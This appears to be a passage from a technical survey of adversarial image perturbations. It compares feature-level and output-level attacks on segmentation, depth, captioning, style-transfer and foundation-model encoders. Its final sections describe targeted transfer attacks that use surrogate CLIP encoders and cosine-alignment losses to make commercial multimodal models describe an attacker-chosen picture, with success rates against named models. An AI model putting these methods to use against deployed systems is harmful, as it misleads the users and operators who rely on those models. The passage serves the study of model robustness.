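Mopuri and colleagues attacked four networks that label each pixel as one of 20 kinds of object or as background. FCN-Alex is based on AlexNet, FCN-8s-VGG and DL-VGG are based on VGG-16, and DL-RN101 is based on ResNet-101. The table gives generalised fooling rates in per cent.

| Perturbation | FCN-Alex | FCN-8s-VGG | DL-VGG | DL-RN101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 14.29 | 9.24 | 10.66 | 8.8 |
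| GD-UAP, no data | 80.15 | 49.42 | 55.90 | 37.06 |
| GD-UAP, range prior | 86.57 | 55.04 | 58.96 | 35.6 |
| GD-UAP, all training photographs | 85.96 | 61.15 | 44.82 | 58.62 |
| GD-UAP, photographs with less background | 89.61 | 67.19 | 66.68 | 56.61 |

Even without data, GD-UAP changes the output at least four times as much as random noise does. As in classification, the ResNet-based network is the hardest to attack without photographs.

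More information about the data does not always help, although Mopuri and colleagues describe the rates as rising steadily with it. On DL-VGG, using real photographs gives a lower rate than using no data. Background makes up 65.4 per cent of the pixels in the training set, so the search mostly finds ways to disturb background features, while mean IoU counts background as only one of 21 classes. Keeping only the 2,833 photographs in which background fills less than half the picture raises the rate on DL-VGG by 22 points. With a loss on the output, the attacker could give background pixels less weight, but an activation loss has no classes to reweight, so the attacker has to correct the imbalance by choosing different images.

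A generalised fooling rate measures how much a perturbation changes the output, which can differ from how much it reduces accuracy. Random noise scores 14.29 per cent on FCN-Alex but lowers the network's mean IoU with the correct maps only from 46.21 to 45.72 per cent. The best GD-UAP perturbation lowers it to 8.03 per cent.

An earlier image-specific attack that uses the pixel labels lowers the same figure to 3.98, and on FCN-8s-VGG it reaches 4.02, compared with 28.05 for GD-UAP. On DL-VGG and DL-RN101, GD-UAP does more damage. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the loss, because the attacks also differ in other ways. The image-specific attack has the easier task, since it computes a new perturbation for every image, but on the two DL networks it had to transfer from another network, while GD-UAP had access to the target's weights.

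### Depth estimation

Monodepth estimates depth from a single photograph of a street. Mopuri and colleagues attacked two versions of it and measured the results on 697 test images. The table below shows the results for the version based on ResNet-50. The last row is for a baseline that ignores the photograph and predicts the average depth in the training set.

| Perturbation | Root-mean-square error (m) | Mean relative error | Pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth (%) | Generalised fooling rate (%) |
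|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.549 | 0.133 | 82.9 | – |
| Random noise | 5.576 | 0.134 | 82.7 | 2.0 |
| GD-UAP, no data | 6.603 | 0.201 | 68.8 | 21.3 |
| GD-UAP, range prior | 9.064 | 0.319 | 46.0 | 47.6 |
| GD-UAP, real images | 10.976 | 0.380 | 70.8 | 24.3 |
| Training-set average | 8.102 | 0.361 | 63.8 | – |

Real images produce larger errors in the first two columns, but the range prior puts far more pixels outside the factor of 1.25. The generalised fooling rate uses that factor as its measure M, so the range prior ranks first by a wide margin.

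A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose ten pixels all have a true depth of 10 metres and the clean prediction is perfect. One perturbation moves six of them to 14 metres, and another moves two of them to 40 metres. The first gives a root-mean-square error of 3.1 metres and leaves 40 per cent of the pixels within the factor. The second gives an error of 13.4 metres and leaves 80 per cent within it. Mopuri and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the depth maps predicted from real images. The perturbation often made the network miss a nearby object and place that part of the scene far away, while the range prior caused smaller errors in more places.

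They conclude that any single measure gives a partial picture, which is why the definition leaves M open. But the formula requires M to have an upper limit and to rise with agreement. Root-mean-square error has no upper limit and falls with agreement, so the generalised fooling rate can't use it directly, even though it is the measure on which real images look strongest. The rate also makes different tasks look more comparable than they are, because 47.6 per cent would mean quite different kinds of failure in depth estimation and segmentation.

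### Captions

Ganeshan and colleagues attacked the captioning model Show-and-Tell, assuming that the attacker knows which public classifier its developers started from but has no access to the finished model. The developers had started with an Inception-v3 trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it for two million steps. Ganeshan and colleagues generated their perturbations on the original classifier in ten steps, with a perturbation limit of 8.

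The main measure is CIDEr, which compares the words and phrases in a caption with those in human captions and gives more weight to rarer ones. Captions for clean images scored 103.21. PGD on the classifier's cross-entropy lowered this to 47.95, and adding momentum or using the least-likely loss made little difference (49.23 and 47.13). The Feature Disruptive Attack lowered it to 4.90. The captioner scored 2.84 when given pure noise instead of a photograph, so its captions after the Feature Disruptive Attack were almost as uninformative as its captions for noise.

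These results fit the earlier finding that much of the original image can still be recovered from a classifier's features after an output attack. The captioner doesn't use the ImageNet label that PGD changed, and it can still describe the image information left in the features.

Ganeshan and colleagues also gave the attacks full access to the captioner. The Feature Disruptive Attack lowered the CIDEr score to 4.14, compared with 31.70 for PGD and 10.80 for an attack designed for captioning models. On two cruder measures of word overlap, the captioning attack did slightly better. An output loss suited to the task therefore closes most of the gap between PGD and the Feature Disruptive Attack.

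### Style transfer

Style-transfer programs render a photograph in the style of a chosen artwork. The original method searches for an image whose features in a trained classifier match the photograph's content and the artwork's style. In Ganeshan and colleagues' examples, this still works when the photograph has been attacked with PGD, but fails when it has been attacked with the Feature Disruptive Attack.

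A later method trains a network to do the repainting in one pass. The network takes in an image and outputs another, without computing class scores. The Feature Disruptive Attack works on this network without modification and visibly spoils the result, though the evidence is only example pictures, with no measured success rate.

Without a class label, an attacker could still maximise the distance between a network's outputs for the clean and perturbed images, whether those outputs are repainted images or depth maps. This loss would not need an internal layer either. Ganeshan and colleagues consider an attack like PGD infeasible on these networks because there is no final layer from which to derive a loss, but that is true only of a loss on labels. Neither the depth nor the style-transfer experiments tested an output-distance loss, so they show that an activation loss works on these networks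 but not that it is the only option.

### One encoder behind many tasks

Developers now often build several applications on one large pretrained image encoder, adding a small network, or head, for each task. This allows a fairer test, because the attacker can target either a head's output or the encoder's features in the same model. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. The feature attack minimises the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed features, after subtracting the average features of a set of training images. It can target either the transformer's patch features or its class token, which summarises the whole image.

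All the attacks changed the pixels by the same root-mean-square amount, about 2.5 levels out of 255. The table shows the remaining performance, in per cent.

| Attack on the smallest DINOv2 | Classification accuracy | Segmentation, mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Output of the classification head | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Output of the segmentation head | 40.6 | 9.2 |
| Class token | 7.9 | 19.2 |
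| Patch features | 0.1 | 11.6 |

Attacking a task's own output loss damages that task most, but attacking patch features does nearly as much damage to both tasks. On the next larger DINOv2, the feature attack damages segmentation even more than the segmentation loss does, reducing mean IoU to 7.5 per cent compared with 8.9. The classification attack also ruins segmentation, but the segmentation attack leaves a good deal of classification accuracy intact.

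*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) compares feature losses with task losses on both segmentation and depth estimation. One of the feature losses minimises the overlap between the clean and perturbed attention weights, which determine how much each patch draws on the others. Under a limit of 8, this loss lowered the mean IoU for segmentation from 42.0 per cent to 0.8 per cent, while a loss on the segmentation output lowered it to 1.0 per cent. For depth, the attention loss raised the root-mean-square error from 0.49 to 1.50, but a loss on the depth output raised it to 2.60. An attacker who can write down the depth loss and has access to the depth head can therefore do much more damage to depth estimates by using that loss.

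The best target inside the network also depends on the task. Silva and colleagues found that attacking attention did more harm to segmentation, depth estimation and captioning, while attacking the encoder's output features did more to classification and image search. They attribute this to the first three tasks' reliance on spatial relations. When BLIP-2, a model that joins an image encoder to a language model, wrote captions, attacking attention cut its CIDEr score, a measure of caption quality, from 129 to 8, and attacking the features cut it to 19.

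The 2019 captioning result assumed that a perturbation survives fine-tuning. Pulfer and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning encoders to classify ImageNet pictures, then attacking them with perturbations made on the original encoders. Accuracy under the feature attack on DINOv2 was 10.4 per cent when they trained only small added matrices (LoRA) and 92.4 per cent when they retrained all the weights. Show-and-Tell's developers had used a reduced learning rate, which may have kept its features close to the original ones. After full fine-tuning of two other encoders, the label attack did more damage than the feature attack, though the test favours the label attack because the task did not change. Accuracy was 77.1 and 75.7 per cent under the label attack, and 87.3 and 84.5 per cent under the feature attack.

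### Disturbing the encoder of a language model

Multimodal language models usually have an image encoder, often the one from CLIP, that turns the picture into patch features, and a projection layer that passes them to the language model. Pulfer and colleagues attacked only the encoder of PaliGemma, an open model of this kind. Its CIDEr score, which measures caption quality, fell from 131.4 to 16.4. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell much less, from 95.9 to 76.0 per cent, perhaps because a model can often guess the answers without seeing the picture.

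Mei and colleagues minimise the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed patch features, without using the text or the language model. They report that captioning scores fall by up to 94.5 per cent and question-answering accuracy by up to 75.7 per cent, under perturbation limits of 2 and 4.

They also give a reason why the disturbance reaches the language model. If the projection layer is linear with weights W, a shift Δ in the patch features becomes WΔ, and

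‖WΔ‖ ≥ σ_min ‖Δ‖,

where σ_min is the smallest singular value of W. As long as σ_min is above zero, no shift can vanish in the projection. The bound guarantees a change in what the language model receives, though not in what it answers.

Mei and colleagues attack the patch features rather than the class token because of a second bound. With 256 patches, an attack on the class token shifts the patch features by at most about a fifth as much as an equally strong attack on the patch features. They prefer the cosine to the L2 distance because the L2 distance can increase along a few dimensions that the projection layer barely uses.

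### Steering a model towards another picture

The attacks above only spoil the answer. A targeted attack tries to make the model describe a different picture of the attacker's choosing. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, point out that a classifier has a fixed list of labels to aim for, whereas these models produce open-ended text and the goal is a meaning. The attacker therefore represents the goal by a target image x_t and minimises

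1 − cos(f(x + δ), f(x_t)),

where f gives the features of an image encoder. For a commercial model with secret weights, f belongs to public surrogates such as CLIP, and the result has to transfer.

Most such attacks use only the final layer. Wang and colleagues list seven examples from 2025 and 2026; their own attack adds selected intermediate layers to the loss. Jia and colleagues match groups of similar patches as well as the summary of the whole image, and report higher success than earlier attacks. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) align the perturbed image with both the target picture and written descriptions of it, over several late layers. They found that some pairs of late image and text layers in CLIP represent the same content at least as similarly as the final pair does. Early layers don't help, because their image and text features do not yet correspond.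 Wang and colleagues compare pictures only with pictures, so this restriction may not apply to their loss.

Wang and colleagues measure success by having the target model describe both the perturbed picture and the target picture. Another language model rates how similar the descriptions are, from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success. The table gives success rates in per cent from two separate sets of tests. M-Attack and MPCAttack are two of the attacks that use only the final layer.

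| Tests by | Attack | Layers in the loss | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3.1 | Claude-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | M-Attack | Final | 23.0 | 27.9 | 44.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | MPCAttack | Final | 38.3 | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Their own | Final and intermediate | 60.8 | 70.2 | 69.2 |
| Nie and colleagues | M-Attack | Final | 29.1 | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Nie and colleagues | Their own | Several late layers | 77.2 | 80.9 | 81.6 |

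The results for M-Attack differ by up to ten points between the two sets, so small differences across them mean little. The attack by Wang and colleagues follows MPCAttack in using five surrogate encoders, which makes MPCAttack the better baseline for it. Its gain over MPCAttack ranges from 2 points on Claude-4.6 to 22 on GPT-5.4. The attack by Nie and colleagues succeeded in 77.1 per cent of cases across ten commercial models, against 36.2 per cent for M-Attack with the same surrogates. It also varies the surrogates at random during the search and penalises uneven results across them, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra layers alone. Letting the target models reason for longer did not reliably protect them.

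Aligning features with a target is very different from making activations large. GD-UAP's objective keeps improving as the norm grows, and it specifies no target features. Suppose the clean image produces activations of (6, 4, 1, 1) in the four-unit layer from earlier, and a target image produces (1, 1, 6, 4). Doubling every clean activation raises the norm from 7.35 to 14.70 but leaves the cosine with the target at 0.37. Changing the activations to (4, 2, 3, 3) instead lowers the norm to 6.16 and raises the cosine to 0.79. The first change is better under GD-UAP's objective, and the second is better for an alignment attack. The untargeted attacks on encoders lie in between, since they move features away from a known point but not toward another.

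At CLIP's final layer, aligning an image's features with a target's is close to maximizing label confidence. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its final features with those of short texts such as "a photo of a dog", using cosine similarity as the class score. An attacker who aligns an image with a written description therefore raises the score of a class that the attacker defined. Aligning it with a target image has a similar effect, to the extent that CLIP gives images and their descriptions similar features.
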